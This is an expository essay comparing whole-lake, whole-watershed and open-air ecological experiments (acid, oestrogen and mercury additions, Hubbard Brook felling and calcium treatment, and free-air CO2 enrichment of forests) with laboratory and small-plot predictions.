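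The more worrying result was how early the damage began. By pH 5.8, the lake had lost two important foods of its lake trout, the fathead minnow and a small shrimp called *Mysis*. The trout became thin. In outline, the chain was:

more acid → *Mysis* and minnows disappear → trout lose much of their food → thinner trout

As the pH fell further, the acid affected fish directly, and no species reproduced below pH 5.4. The researchers estimated that if those conditions continued, the last old fish would die within about a decade, leaving the lake with none. But the first three links had already taken effect in water where a fed laboratory trout might have seemed healthy. To predict the harm, a toxicologist would have had to test *Mysis* and the minnow as well, and to know that the trout in this lake depended on them.

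The lake's chemistry has since returned to its original state, but IISD Experimental Lakes Area reports that decades later there were still fewer than half as many trout as before the experiment, and that they grew more slowly. In the station's 50th field season, researchers put *Mysis* back into the lake to see whether the trout would recover. Reintroducing *Mysis* also tests the proposed chain, because if the trout remain scarce once *Mysis* is common again, a lack of *Mysis* can't fully explain their decline.

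### A contraceptive hormone in Lake 260

Sewage contains natural oestrogens and the synthetic one used in birth-control pills. Biologists had found eggs developing in the testes of male fish downstream of sewage outfalls, but did not know whether this reduced fish numbers. Kidd, Blanchfield and colleagues tested this in the 34-hectare Lake 260 (*Collapse of a fish population after exposure to a synthetic estrogen*, 2007). They studied the lake for two years, added the synthetic oestrogen during the ice-free seasons of the next three, and then monitored the lake for two more. The average concentration was about 5 to 6 nanograms per litre, which is within the range found in municipal wastewater.

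Seven weeks after the additions began, male fathead minnows contained about a thousand times as much egg-yolk protein as males in the reference lakes. By spring 2003, four of nine males had egg cells in their testes. The population collapsed in autumn 2002, when almost no young fish appeared. The catch in standard nets averaged 180 and 50 fish in the two years before the additions and had fallen to 0.1 by the fifth year after they began.

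Minnow numbers fluctuate a great deal even without any hormone. In Lake 442, one of the reference lakes, the catch ranged from about 10 to 490 over the same seven years, so a fall from 180 to 50 would be weak evidence of a hormone effect. The near absence of young fish for several years in a row is better evidence, since this did not happen in Lake 442. Few of these minnows live past two and most spawn in only one season, so two years of failed reproduction are enough to ruin the population. The pearl dace, a longer-lived minnow in the same lake, did not collapse during the study.

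Laboratory tests had predicted the direct effect well. Fish in tanks had reproduced poorly at concentrations in or below the range of 1 to 5 nanograms per litre, and *Long-Term Exposure to Environmental Concentrations of the Pharmaceutical Ethynylestradiol Causes Reproductive Failure* (Nash, Kime and colleagues, 2004) had reported such failure in breeding zebrafish. Kidd said in The Naked Scientists' *Female Hormones Feminising Fish* that the feminized males in the lake did not surprise her team. It was unclear what would happen to the population, because wild populations can sometimes compensate for such harm. *Assessing the population relevance of endocrine‐disrupting effects for nontarget vertebrates* cites field evidence that many have kept up their numbers despite hormone effects like those seen in the laboratory.

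The laboratory tests could not show the effects on the rest of the food web. Kidd (2015) explains in *The birth control pill in municipal wastewaters* that the lake trout declined because they lost their food supply, and that several kinds of invertebrates increased, probably because fewer fish were eating them. Realistic concentrations had harmed zooplankton and algae in the laboratory, but neither declined in the lake, according to the student poster by Van Bastelaere and colleagues.

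The poster reports that hormone concentrations were two to five times lower in the deep water that larger fish preferred. This makes it less likely that the hormone also harmed the trout directly, though it doesn't rule that out.

A tank experiment found part of the indirect effect, although Michael Paterson, who worked on the lake, said in IISD's *New study finds estrogen has detrimental and surprising effects on freshwater wildlife* that "small-scale studies would never have revealed the true environmental impacts". In *Synthetic estrogen directly affects fish biomass*, the same hormone had no large effect on tanks that held only algae and zooplankton. In tanks that also held roach, a fish that eats zooplankton, fish biomass fell and zooplankton increased. The dose was 28 nanograms per litre, about five times that in Lake 260, so the tanks do not show how strong the effect would be at the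 lower concentration. They also had no trout, so they could not show that the top predator would run short of food.

Laboratory tests can also exaggerate a direct effect. Van Bastelaere and colleagues describe tests in which silver nanoparticles were acutely toxic to a single species of alga. When researchers added such particles to a whole lake, the algal community hardly changed, probably because natural processes affected it much more strongly. A toxicity test on one species is a sensible first step, but whether or not it finds harm, it does not establish what will happen in a lake.

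### Labelled mercury in Lake 658

Mercury from coal burning and other sources falls on lakes and the land around them. Microbes, mostly in sediment and oxygen-poor water, convert some of it into methylmercury, a poison that accumulates in fish and in the people who eat them. Governments have agreed to cut mercury emissions, but it was unclear how soon mercury levels in fish would fall. Researchers could not easily find out by observing lakes, because a lake contains mercury deposited over decades, and its fish are also affected by fishing, climate and new species.

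Blanchfield, Rudd and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evidence for recovery of mercury-contaminated fish populations*, used mercury isotopes, forms of the element whose atoms differ in mass, to distinguish newly added mercury from mercury already there. From 2001 they added one isotope to the surface of Lake 658, and two others to the wetland and the higher ground around it. They could then measure how much of the mercury in a pike's muscle had come from each place. They stopped the additions after the 2007 season and followed the recovery for eight years.

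The additions to the lake surface roughly doubled the mercury entering the lake. The table shows how much they raised methylmercury above what it would otherwise have been, and how quickly the labelled part declined afterward.

| | Increase after 7 years of additions | Decline after additions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 60% | 81% in 3 years |
| Top 2 cm of sediment | 30% | 35% in 3 years |
| Small prey fish | 45–57% | 85–91% in 8 years |
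| Northern pike | over 40% | 76% in 8 years |
| Lake whitefish | over 40% | 38% in 8 years |

The recovery of the pike population in Lake 658 would have been difficult to predict from a tank experiment. Fish in cold northern lakes lose methylmercury very slowly, so years of tests on contaminated pike in clean water would suggest a slow recovery. Pike that the researchers recaptured in the lake six to eight years later had lost little or none of their labelled mercury. Yet the average amount per pike halved in 4.2 years, because old fish died and young ones grew up on cleaner food. The whitefish recovered more slowly, probably in part because they live longer. Their median age was 17 years, compared with 3 for the pike.

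The labels also solve much of the problem of having only one treated lake. A warm year could change how much methylmercury forms, but it would affect labelled and unlabelled mercury alike. The researchers can therefore be very confident about where the mercury in their fish came from, but less confident that pike elsewhere will recover as fast, since that depends on how long the fish live and what they eat.

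Fifteen years was still too short to follow the slow movement of mercury from the land into the lake. Most of the mercury sprayed on the land stayed in the soil and plants or returned to the air, and the mercury sprayed on higher ground made up less than 1 percent of the mercury in runoff. Old mercury will continue to wash out of such soils after emissions fall, so lakes with large watersheds should improve more slowly. The experiment shows that fish respond quickly once less mercury enters the lake, but this may happen some time after emissions fall.

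### Pushing Peter Lake towards a shift

A lake dominated by minnows can resist a shift to bass. Adult bass eat small fish, but small fish can eat or outcompete young bass, so whichever group is abundant tends to keep the other scarce. When Carpenter's team put 80 bass into minnow-dominated Peter Lake in 1996, none survived the winter. Ecologists suspect that such systems change little under gradual pressure until they reach a threshold, then change a lot.

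Theory suggests that there should be a warning. Far from the threshold, a lake recovers quickly from small disturbances such as a windy day. Near it, recovery slows, so one disturbance has not faded before the next arrives. In a simple model, a measurement such as chlorophyll keeps a fraction *φ* of yesterday's departure from its average, and random disturbances with variance *σ*² are added each day. The variance of the measurement is then

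*σ*² / (1 − *φ*²)

If recovery slows so that *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large, even though the disturbances are no stronger. Values on successive days also become more alike. Researchers can see both changes in daily records without knowing where the threshold is.

Carpenter and colleagues tested this in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added bass to Peter Lake over three years and monitored neighboring Paul Lake. Signals of this kind appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. The bass then stayed, and Carpenter said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nature's warning signal* that "once that top predator is dominant, it's very hard to dislodge."

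In *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) tested whether a warning could come early enough to act on. They slowly fertilized Peter Lake and stopped when the warning statistics passed limits they had set in advance. The algae soon fell to levels like those in unfertilized Paul Lake, while Tuesday Lake, which they continued to fertilize, had a large bloom.

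The algae declined when the fertilizer stopped, which was unsurprising because Lakes 303 and 304 had also recovered quickly. It is more informative that the statistics reached the limits in time. But the researchers knew which change to look for, measured the lake constantly and could end the treatment the same day. A manager whose phosphorus comes from a hundred farms would need a much earlier warning, and would also need to know how often the same statistics give false alarms in undisturbed lakes. Experiments on so few lakes provide little evidence about the false alarm rate.

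### Sticklebacks in nine Alaskan lakes

Most of these experiments treated one or two lakes, but one on the Kenai Peninsula in Alaska uses nine. It was possible because several small lakes there needed restocking. Anglers had introduced northern pike, which eliminated the native fish. In 2018 the state's fish and game department killed the pike with rotenone, and the native fish to put back then had to be chosen.

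*Designing eco‐evolutionary experiments for restoration projects* explains how biologists turned this decision into an experiment. They wanted to know whether two types of threespine stickleback, a small fish, would affect a lake differently. One type feeds mainly on the bottom and the other mainly on zooplankton in open water. For each type, the team decided to mix fish from four source populations, and they took account of lake size when assigning the fish to lakes. If they had taken each type from only one lake, any difference might have come from a peculiarity of that population. With a different source population in each lake, nobody could have separated the effect of the source from that of the lake. A mixture also has more genetic variety, which may help the fish adapt.

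The biologists chose real lakes because, in their words, a tank can give "the 'right' answer" for "the 'wrong' reason" when it produces the same effect as nature through a different mechanism. They are right, but using a lake doesn't entirely remove the problem. Peter Lake also gave the predicted answer for the wrong reason in 1985, and the researchers discovered this only because they had measured the minnows and zooplankton as well as the algae. The Alaskan team will also need to measure what the sticklebacks eat, not just compare the lakes at the end.

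### The harm done to treated lakes

Whole-lake experiments on pollutants deliberately damage a lake, and the damage can last for years. Lake 223 still has fewer trout than it had before researchers acidified it. In Lake 260, the minnow population continued to fail for two years after the hormone additions ended, and IISD says that changes in the food web lasted long after the hormone was no longer detectable. Lake 260 did recover in some respects. *Recovery of a Wild Fish Population from Whole-Lake Additions* reports that egg-yolk protein in male minnows had returned to its original level within three years of the last addition.

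The usual justification for deliberately polluting a lake is that people were already polluting far more lakes without measuring the results. In the 1970s and 1980s, fish populations were deteriorating in hundreds of thousands of lakes. IISD Experimental Lakes Area credits the Lake 223 work, together with other studies, with providing evidence for laws that cut industrial emissions. Even a small part of that benefit seems to justify losing half the trout in one lake. The argument is weaker when the result is unlikely to change anyone's decision, or when researchers could answer the question well enough with a tank.

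Researchers can also limit the damage. Kidd's team kept the hormone within the range already found in wastewater, and Blanchfield's team raised mercury deposition only to levels like those in more polluted regions. Lake 658 is closed to fishing, so nobody was eating its pike, and the researchers sampled the fish without killing them. The Alaskan team avoided much of the difficulty by working where fish had to be restored anyway. They consider it wrong to introduce a species where it isn't native or could spread beyond its native range, and generally wrong to add fish to an existing population unless the newcomers would help that population.

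Whole-lake experiments are easiest to justify for pollutants that are already widespread, but by then much of the harm may have happened. Deliberately releasing a new chemical that might persist for centuries, or an organism that could escape, is much harder to defend, so researchers have to study these mainly in containers. Repeating a harmful treatment is also hard to justify. If one lake has already lost its minnows, an ecologist who wants to treat four more lakes has to explain why the extra certainty is worth losing four more populations.

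## Whole-watershed experiments in forests

The experiment on Lake 658 was too short to follow mercury's slow movement out of the surrounding soil. Losses from soil are easier to study in a small forested watershed. Researchers at Hubbard Brook have analysed stream water every week for over sixty years, and in that time they have felled the trees in some watersheds and added calcium to another.

### The small-watershed method

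The bedrock under Hubbard Brook is nearly watertight, so the water that falls on a watershed can leave only by the stream or by evaporation, mostly from leaves. At the bottom of each watershed, the stream passes through a weir, a small dam with a V-shaped notch, and the height of the water there gives the flow. Researchers multiply the flow by the concentration of an element to find how much of it leaves, and they collect rain and snow to estimate how much enters. The budget is

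input − output = change in storage

Evaporation is the least certain output of water. In the hydrology chapter of Hubbard Brook's online book, Green and Campbell explain that it is difficult to measure directly, so researchers calculate it as precipitation minus streamflow. This works only if storage hardly changes, so the researchers start their year on 1 June, when the amount of water in the ground is most stable from year to year. On average, about 60 percent of precipitation leaves by the stream. With 1,300 millimetres of precipitation, that is 780 millimetres, which leaves 520 for evaporation. If 50 of those 520 millimetres were seeping away through cracks in the rock, true evaporation would be 470, and the estimate would be 11 percent too high.

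The nitrogen budget is less certain, because bacteria can take nitrogen from the air or return it there (denitrification) without it passing the weir. Morse, Durán and Groffman (2015) note in *Soil Denitrification Fluxes in a Northern Hardwood Forest* that measured nitrogen inputs and losses do not balance in several well-studied forests in the region, and that denitrification may be the missing loss.

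Changes in soil nitrogen are also hard to measure. Figures in *Give and Take* (Marinos, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) imply that the upper soil of one Hubbard Brook watershed once held about 4,300 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Losing 8 kilograms per hectare in a year would be obvious in the stream but would reduce the nitrogen in the soil by only 0.2 percent, too little for soil samples to detect.

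Researchers compare the treated watershed with an untreated one nearby, measuring both before and after the treatment. Watershed 6 is the usual reference for stream chemistry.

### Felling Watershed 2

In November and December 1965, workers cut down all the trees in Watershed 2. They felled the trees onto snow, which protected the soil, and left the wood in place. According to the Ecological Society of America's teaching material on the experiment, a helicopter sprayed herbicide the following June, and workers sprayed the surviving plants from the ground for two more summers. Starting in 1969, they let the vegetation regrow.

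In *Effects of Forest Cutting and Herbicide Treatment on Nutrient Budgets*, Likens, Bormann and colleagues (1970) report that streamflow was 39 percent higher than expected in the first year and 28 percent higher in the second. This was unsurprising, since there were no leaves to evaporate water. Nitrate concentration rose far more, to 41 times the undisturbed level in the first year and 56 times in the second, and was almost continuously above the limit recommended for drinking water. The extra water alone would have diluted the nitrate, so it cannot explain the increase.

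The table gives the net losses in 1967–68, in kilograms per hectare.

| Element | Watershed 2, felled | Watershed 6, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen in nitrate | 142 | normally a net gain |
| Calcium | 90 | 9.2 |
| Potassium | 36 | 1.6 |
| Aluminium | 24 | 3.1 |
| Magnesium | 18 | 2.6 |
| Sodium | 17 | 7.0 |

In an intact forest, microbes decomposing dead leaves release ammonium, and roots take up much of it. With the plants dead, ammonium accumulated and soil bacteria converted it to nitrate, which also produces acid. Soil holds nitrate only weakly, so rain washed it into the stream. The hydrogen ions from the acid displaced calcium and other elements from soil particles, and these washed out too. In outline:

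no uptake by plants → ammonium builds up → bacteria make nitrate and acid → nitrate and calcium wash out

The other measurements fit this explanation. The stream's pH fell from 5.1 to 4.3. Potassium loss, which matters because plants need potassium in large amounts, was over twenty times that in Watershed 6, while the loss of sodium, which they don't need, was only about 2.4 times as high. Aluminium is not a plant nutrient either, but its loss was nearly eight times as high, probably because acid dissolves it.

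The herbicide makes Watershed 2 a good test of how plants affect a forest's nutrients, but a poor guide to the effects of logging. Loggers remove wood and their machines disturb the soil, but they usually let new plants grow. Green and Campbell report that sites at Hubbard Brook regain 90 percent of a mature forest's leaf area within six to ten years of cutting, and that the extra streamflow lasts only a few years. In Watershed 2, the researchers prevented this recovery for three summers. Using its nitrate figures to predict losses from an ordinary clear-cut would therefore probably give too high an estimate.

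However, ordinary logging can also have long-lasting effects. *Evidence for a Regime Shift in Nitrogen Export from a Forested Watershed* reports that nitrogen losses stayed high through 36 years of records after a clear-cut at Coweeta in North Carolina. One apparent cause was the growth of black locust, a tree whose bacteria fix nitrogen, after the cut. The length of the effect therefore depended partly on which species grew back, and researchers could not study this at Watershed 2 while the herbicide prevented regrowth.

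### Adding calcium to Watershed 1

By the 1990s, acid rain had washed much of the calcium out of Hubbard Brook's soil, and researchers suspected the shortage was slowing tree growth. They first altered the soil chemistry of small plots, which Fahey and Likens expected would help them design a treatment for a whole watershed. In October 1999, a helicopter spread calcium silicate pellets over the 11.8 hectares of Watershed 1, adding about 1.2 tonnes of calcium per hectare.

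The soil and stream became less acidic, and the trees grew better, as predicted. *Acid rain mitigation experiment shifts a forested watershed* (Rosi-Marshall, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2016) also reports an unexpected result. About a decade after the treatment, the stream began to carry much more inorganic nitrogen, mostly as nitrate, and by 2013 it was exporting 30 times as much as the streams of adjacent reference watersheds. Marinos and colleagues date the start of the rise to about 2008, nearly nine years after the treatment. Gene Likens says the team noticed it in 2010, in the Cary Institute's *Neutralizing acidic forest soils boosts tree growth, causes spike in nitrogen export*.

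The 30-fold difference is large partly because the reference streams now carry hardly any nitrogen. In absolute terms, the increase was less than 8 kilograms per hectare a year, under 6 percent of the net nitrate loss from Watershed 2. But it still turned the forest from a net sink of nitrogen into a net source while its trees were growing faster.

This contradicted the common view that plant growth is the main control on how well an ecosystem retains its nutrients. According to a conference abstract by Bernhardt, Rosi-Marshall and colleagues (2015), ecologists had come to that view primarily through experiments that removed vegetation and comparisons of forests at different stages of regrowth. Watershed 2 had shown that a forest without plants loses nitrogen, but a forest with faster-growing plants doesn't necessarily keep more of it, because something else may also change how quickly the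 soil releases nitrogen.

### What a five-year study would have concluded

If the researchers had stopped in 2004, they would have reported a success. The soil was less acidic, the forest was recovering, and the stream carried no more nitrogen than neighbouring streams. Streamflow had fallen by about 20 percent for the first three years, apparently because the trees were using more water, but they would have reported this as a temporary side effect. Likens told the Cary Institute that "for nearly ten years, it looked like our predictions were correct".

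More careful analysis of the stream probably wouldn't have provided an earlier warning. Marinos and colleagues expected storms to begin flushing extra nitrate out of the soil before the yearly total rose. They compared nitrate during high flows with nitrate a week earlier, and calculated how steeply it increased with flow. The median slope was 0.11 before the treatment, 0.10 from 1999 to 2007, and 0.20 from 2007 to 2014. The flushing therefore began along with the larger losses and gave no warning of them, unlike the early signals in Peter Lake.

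There was an earlier sign in the upper soil, which lost 1,333 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, or 31 percent of its organic nitrogen, over the first twelve years. Much of this loss apparently came within the first several years, so a five-year study with enough soil samples might have found it. Even then, the researchers would have had trouble predicting how the stream would change, because it carried away only a small part of the missing nitrogen. At 8 kilograms a year for all twelve years, it would have removed 96 of the 1,333 kilograms. The rest may have left as gas or moved into deeper soil, both of which are among the poorly measured parts of the nitrogen budget.

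The delay also differs from the gradual adjustment of a lake's nitrogen described earlier, which starts at once and then slows. A researcher who fitted such a curve to the first five years of stream data from Watershed 1 would have predicted no effect.

### Finding the cause in soil samples

The rise in nitrogen had several possible explanations. Less acidic soil might have suited the microbes that decompose organic matter. The calcium might have taken years to reach deeper soil and released nitrogen only then. Or the treatment might have changed the trees and, through them, the litter on the forest floor. All three could produce the same increase in nitrate at the weir, so researchers turned to smaller experiments to distinguish between them.

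For *Accelerated soil nitrogen cycling*, Marinos, Groffman and colleagues collected soil from twelve plots in Watershed 1 and twelve in a reference watershed, in August 2015 and March 2016. They incubated the leaf litter, the decomposed layer beneath it, and the top ten centimetres of mineral soil separately in the laboratory.

Earlier routine tests had found no effect of the calcium, but they measured only the net release of nitrogen. Microbes release ammonium as they decompose litter and also take some back to grow, so both rates can increase without changing the net release. To measure the two rates separately, the researchers added ammonium labelled with a heavy isotope of nitrogen. Microbes dilute the label as they release ordinary ammonium, so the speed of dilution gives the rate of release.

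Microbes in the litter from Watershed 1 released 98 micrograms of nitrogen per gram and took back 70 as ammonium, compared with 72 and 47 in the reference litter. The net release was therefore nearly the same, at 28 micrograms in the Watershed 1 litter and 25 in the reference litter, which explains why the routine tests had missed the change. In the field, rain or melting snow can wash some of the ammonium away before microbes recapture it. Marinos and colleagues estimated that the extra release was about 180 kilograms per hectare a year, so losing around 5 percent of it would account for the extra nitrogen in the stream. The estimate is rough because it extends laboratory rates to a whole year outdoors, but it shows that the explanation is plausible.

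The results also count against two of the proposed causes. Release was no faster in the deeper layers, and the extra nitrogen in soil water came mainly from the upper, organic layers, so the slow descent of calcium is an unlikely explanation. The rates were also unrelated to a sample's acidity, calcium or aluminium, which makes a direct chemical effect on the microbes less likely. Tests in 2000–2002 had found no change in the release or recapture of nitrogen, so whatever sped them up took time to develop.

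Marinos and colleagues think the most plausible cause is a gradual change in the trees. Sugar maple increased and beech declined over the decade after the treatment, and maple litter decomposes quickly and releases its nitrogen readily. They acknowledge that this explanation still needs evidence. One test would be to compare litter under maples with litter under beeches in both watersheds.

The small experiments were useful here because researchers already knew what they had to explain. If they had mixed calcium silicate into jars of soil in 1999 and measured the nitrogen for a few weeks, they could have tested its direct chemical effect. But if the trees were the cause, they would have missed it no matter how many jars they used, because the jars would have contained no maples.

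### Nitrate that disappears before the weir

A weir measures what reaches the bottom of the stream, which can be less than the forest has lost. An ice storm in January 1998 damaged over 30 percent of the tree crowns in a band across the experimental watersheds. *In-stream uptake dampens effects of major forest disturbance on watershed nitrogen export* (Bernhardt, Likens and colleagues, 2003) reported that the streams took up some of the nitrate coming from the damaged forest. A researcher who had only the weir data would have underestimated the damage to the forest's nitrogen cycle.

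The same thing happened in Watershed 1. In *Give and Take*, Marinos and colleagues used monthly samples from five points along the stream to compare the nitrate passing the weir with the largest amount passing any point upstream. Before the treatment, there was no consistent loss between the two. Afterward, the stream removed an average of 71 percent of the nitrate in June, 63 percent in July and 68 percent in September. In an average June, the largest amount passing upstream was therefore about three and a half times the amount that reached the weir.

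The effect on the yearly total is smaller, because the stream carries most of its water during the spring snowmelt, and the researchers detected no nitrate removal when flow was high. They suspect that bacteria in the streambed were turning the nitrate into gas, since they saw no growth of algae that could have absorbed it, but their data on this were limited.

This also affects how ecologists interpret long records. Nitrate has declined in streams across the region, and Bernhardt, Likens and colleagues (2005) argue in *Can't See the Forest for the Stream?* that processing within streams could help explain a substantial part of the decline. To find out where the nitrogen goes, researchers have to sample above the weir. In another chapter of the online book, Fahey describes how they now collect water from several soil depths and from points along the streams of Watersheds 1, 5 and 6.

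### Results from 2025 and 2026

The treatment of Watershed 5 was closer to ordinary logging than that of Watershed 2. In 1983 and 1984, workers cut its trees and removed all the wood and branches, and the forest then regrew. *Forest recovery after deforestation is fueled by mineral weathering* (Bernhardt, Rosi and colleagues, 2025) compared six decades of data from Watersheds 1, 5 and 6. For nearly forty years after the cut, the stream in Watershed 5 carried extra calcium and silica and was less acidic. The increase was larger and lasted longer than the one in Watershed 1, where researchers had added tonnes of calcium silicate.

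They think the regrowing trees were short of phosphorus and got it by breaking down minerals in the soil. Roots release organic acids that dissolve apatite, a mineral containing both phosphorus and calcium, and the calcium that the trees don't need washes into the stream. *Forests weather soil cations and lose them to streams* (Hall, 2025), a commentary on the paper, reports that the harvest removed about 90 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare and that the extra calcium implies weathering has since released about 70.

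Measurements at the weir could not have shown this directly, because the stream carries away only about 0.04 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare each year, while the trees take up about 10. The researchers had to infer it from other elements. The stream water also became less acidic while the soil was still losing the calcium that protects it from acid, so someone monitoring only the stream might wrongly conclude that the whole watershed was recovering.

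It is less clear whether other forests will lose nitrogen as Watershed 1 did. *Recovery of Soils From Acidic Deposition May Exacerbate Nitrogen Export* raises the possibility for forests whose soils are becoming less acidic now that the rain is cleaner. The evidence so far from Hubbard Brook suggests otherwise. Hubbard Brook LTER's *What's New* (2026) reports that nitrogen in the leaves of the three main hardwoods peaked in the early 2000s and has since fallen significantly, which suggests the forest is becoming short of nitrogen. But untreated soil is recovering much more slowly than the soil in Watershed 1, which got its calcium in a single month and still took almost nine years to start losing nitrogen to the stream.

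## Small-scale predictions tested in open forests, grasslands and the ocean

If the trees at Hubbard Brook are running short of nitrogen, they may gain less from the extra carbon dioxide in the air than experiments on young trees suggested. Ecologists have tested that prediction in open forests, and have compared small experiments on warming, plant diversity and ocean iron with what happens at larger scales. A small experiment can correctly predict the direction of an effect but not its size, or predict both correctly but only for the first few years, so it helps to check direction, size and duration separately.

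### Carbon dioxide and young trees

Plants build sugar from carbon dioxide, so more of it in the air should make trees grow faster and store more carbon, which would slow climate change. Researchers first tested this on seedlings in growth chambers and greenhouses, and later on saplings in open-top chambers, which have clear walls but no roof. *A meta-analysis of elevated CO2 effects on woody plant mass* (Curtis and Wang, 1998) combined more than 500 reports, most of them on young plants. At about twice the normal concentration, woody plants gained 31 percent more mass in good conditions, but only 16 percent where soil nutrients were scarce. *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry*, a report by the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), gave increases in growth rate of up to 60 percent for young trees rooted in the ground.

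Young trees can exaggerate the effect of extra carbon dioxide because their growth compounds. A sapling puts part of its growth into new leaves, which let it grow faster, so its mass after *t* years is roughly proportional to e^(*rt*), where *r* is its growth rate. If extra carbon dioxide raises *r* from 1.0 to 1.1 per year, after four years the sapling is e^0.4 times as heavy as it would otherwise be, or 49 percent heavier. Once the crowns of neighbouring trees meet, new leaves mostly shade old ones and the compounding stops. Chambers also warm the air, block some light and are too small for a mature oak.

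### Open-air trials at Oak Ridge and in two mature forests

Free-air enrichment raises the carbon dioxide concentration around plants without enclosing them. Pipes around a plot release the gas into the wind, and a computer adjusts the flow to keep the concentration near a target. The Oak Ridge experiment in Tennessee used a sweetgum plantation that was ten years old in 1997. According to ORNL, the laboratory that ran the experiment, researchers kept two plots at 550 parts per million and three as controls for 12 years.

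After six years, the enriched plots were producing significantly more plant matter, and the team described the response as consistent and sustained. After ten years, they wrote in *Ten-year record of forest response to elevated CO2* that this conclusion "must be revised". *CO2 enhancement of forest productivity constrained by limited nitrogen availability* (Norby, Warren and colleagues, 2010) reports that the gain in yearly production fell from 24 percent in 2001–2003 to 9 percent in 2008. *Carbon dioxide stimulation of photosynthesis in Liquidambar styraciflua is not sustained* reports that photosynthesis in the leaves was about 45 percent higher after three years, but the gain had disappeared after twelve.

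The researchers' explanation was that the trees ran short of nitrogen. As a plantation ages, more of its nitrogen ends up in wood and in slowly decomposing soil matter, where the trees cannot use it. Extra carbon dioxide speeds this up by making the trees grow faster. The fall in leaf nitrogen supports this explanation, as does the extra growth of sweetgums that researchers fertilized next to the experiment. This evidence is very important because only two plots received extra carbon dioxide, so the growth figures alone could reflect some peculiarity of those plots.

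Jiang, Medlyn and colleagues (2019), in *The fate of carbon in a mature forest under carbon dioxide enrichment*, tracked carbon through a eucalypt forest near Sydney that had been unmanaged for at least 90 years. They raised carbon dioxide by 150 parts per million, or 38 percent, in three plots and compared them with three others for four years. The enriched forest took up 12 percent more carbon, but the amount it stored did not increase significantly. About half of the extra carbon returned to the air from the soil, and a fifth from the tree stems. Researchers had earlier used seven computer models of the forest to identify three possible outcomes: more growth, photosynthesis held back by poor soil, or more respiration by the plants. Jiang and colleagues conclude that their data support none of the three.

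The third trial is in a wood of 180-year-old oaks in central England. Norby, Loader and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced woody biomass production in a mature temperate forest under elevated CO2*, also compared three enriched plots with three controls and aimed for the same CO2 increase of 150 parts per million. Over seven years the enriched oaks grew 10 percent more than the controls. Most of the extra production went into wood, which can hold carbon for decades, rather than into leaves or fine roots, which soon decompose.

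This result is encouraging but not very secure. By chance, the plots that received the gas were already growing faster before the experiment, so the researchers corrected for this using tree rings. No single year showed a significant difference. The researchers calculated that a significant result for total production in one year would have required a 45 percent increase, or 28 plots per treatment. For tree growth over all seven years they report *p* = 0.028, but the test seems to treat repeated measurements of the same plots as largely independent. If the six plots count as only six units, the same test statistic gives a *p* of about 0.08.

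### Why the mature forests disagree

The most likely reason is a difference in soil nutrients. The eucalypts grow on soil with very little phosphorus, and *Nitrogen and Phosphorus Retranslocation of Leaves and Stemwood* reports that trees at the site grew more when researchers added phosphorus. The oaks show no clear shortage of phosphorus or nitrogen, and they receive nitrogen from the air, some of it from nearby farms and industry. Mingkai Jiang had already said in the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Don’t look to mature forests to soak up carbon dioxide emissions* that storage could increase only where trees were younger or soils more fertile.

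*Faster-and-tighter nitrogen cycle supports mature forest productivity under elevated CO2* (Rumeau, Mayoral and colleagues, 2026) explains how the oaks get enough nitrogen. Soil microbes in the enriched plots released an extra 26 kilograms of usable nitrogen per hectare a year, and the trees took up an extra 13 kilograms. The roots of enriched oaks release more sugars and other carbon compounds, which probably feed the microbes. Researchers had looked for a similar increase in nitrogen release at Oak Ridge and in the eucalypt forest but had not found one.

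The extra supply may not last. Rumeau and colleagues estimate that the enriched oaks store about 17 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in wood each year, compared with 12 in the controls. Only 10.7 kilograms arrive from the air, so the rest has to come from the soil. They expect the total soil stock to last for decades but think the part that microbes can easily release may run out much sooner. Nitrogen pollution is also declining in Britain, so less may arrive from the air. The Oak Ridge response also looked sustained after six years, so seven good years in the oak wood are weak evidence that the response will last another ten.

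Fertility may not fully explain the differing results. *Carbon Flux and Growth in Mature Deciduous Forest Trees* (Körner, Asshoff and colleagues, 2005) reports that enriching the crowns of 35-metre trees with carbon dioxide produced no overall increase in stem growth after four years, although more carbon flowed through the trees. The disagreement between the eucalypts and the oaks may also be smaller than it looks. The oak plots gained 90 to 100 grams of extra wood per square metre a year, which is about 45 to 50 grams of carbon, since carbon makes up about half the weight of dry wood. In the eucalypt forest, the estimated gain in stored carbon was 22 grams, with a standard deviation of 176. That uncertainty could easily hide a gain as large as the oaks', although the eucalypts' trunks also showed no significant extra growth.

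The growth effects measured in chambers were also closer to the open-air results than the raw percentages suggest, because most chamber studies doubled the carbon dioxide and the open-air trials did not. In 2022 the enriched oaks grew in air with 573 parts per million and the controls in air with 424, a difference of 35 percent. If growth responds to the logarithm of the concentration, Curtis and Wang's 31 percent for a doubling becomes 12 percent at this dose, and their 16 percent for poor soils becomes 7 percent. The oaks' 10 percent lies between the two. The comparison is rough, since the chamber figures measure total mass and the oak figure measures yearly growth. The chamber studies' more serious failure was their short duration, since a sapling in fresh soil for three years has no time to use up the soil's nitrogen.

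### Warming and the start of spring

To find out how climate change will affect when plants leaf and flower, ecologists warm small outdoor plots with infrared lamps, buried cables or clear-sided chambers. They then record how many days earlier the plants leaf or flower for each degree of warming. They can calculate the same measure for unheated places by comparing warm and cool years in records kept over decades.

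Wolkovich, Cook and colleagues (2012), in *Warming experiments underpredict plant phenological responses to climate change*, compared warming experiments with long-term records for 1,634 plant species on four continents. For each degree of warming, leafing advanced 4 times as much in the long-term records as in the experiments, and flowering advanced 8.5 times as much. Even for species that appeared in both kinds of study, the results did not match in size or direction. Neither the length of the experiments nor the amount of warming seemed to explain the gap.

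The long-term records are not experiments, so their disagreement with the plots does not show that the plots are wrong. A warm spring may also be sunnier or have an earlier snowmelt, and either could bring leaves out sooner. Wolkovich and colleagues acknowledged that these factors might make the effect of temperature look larger in the records than it is. They also suspected that the equipment in the plots hides part of the effect of warmth, because some of it shades the plants and most of it dries the soil, which could delay growth.

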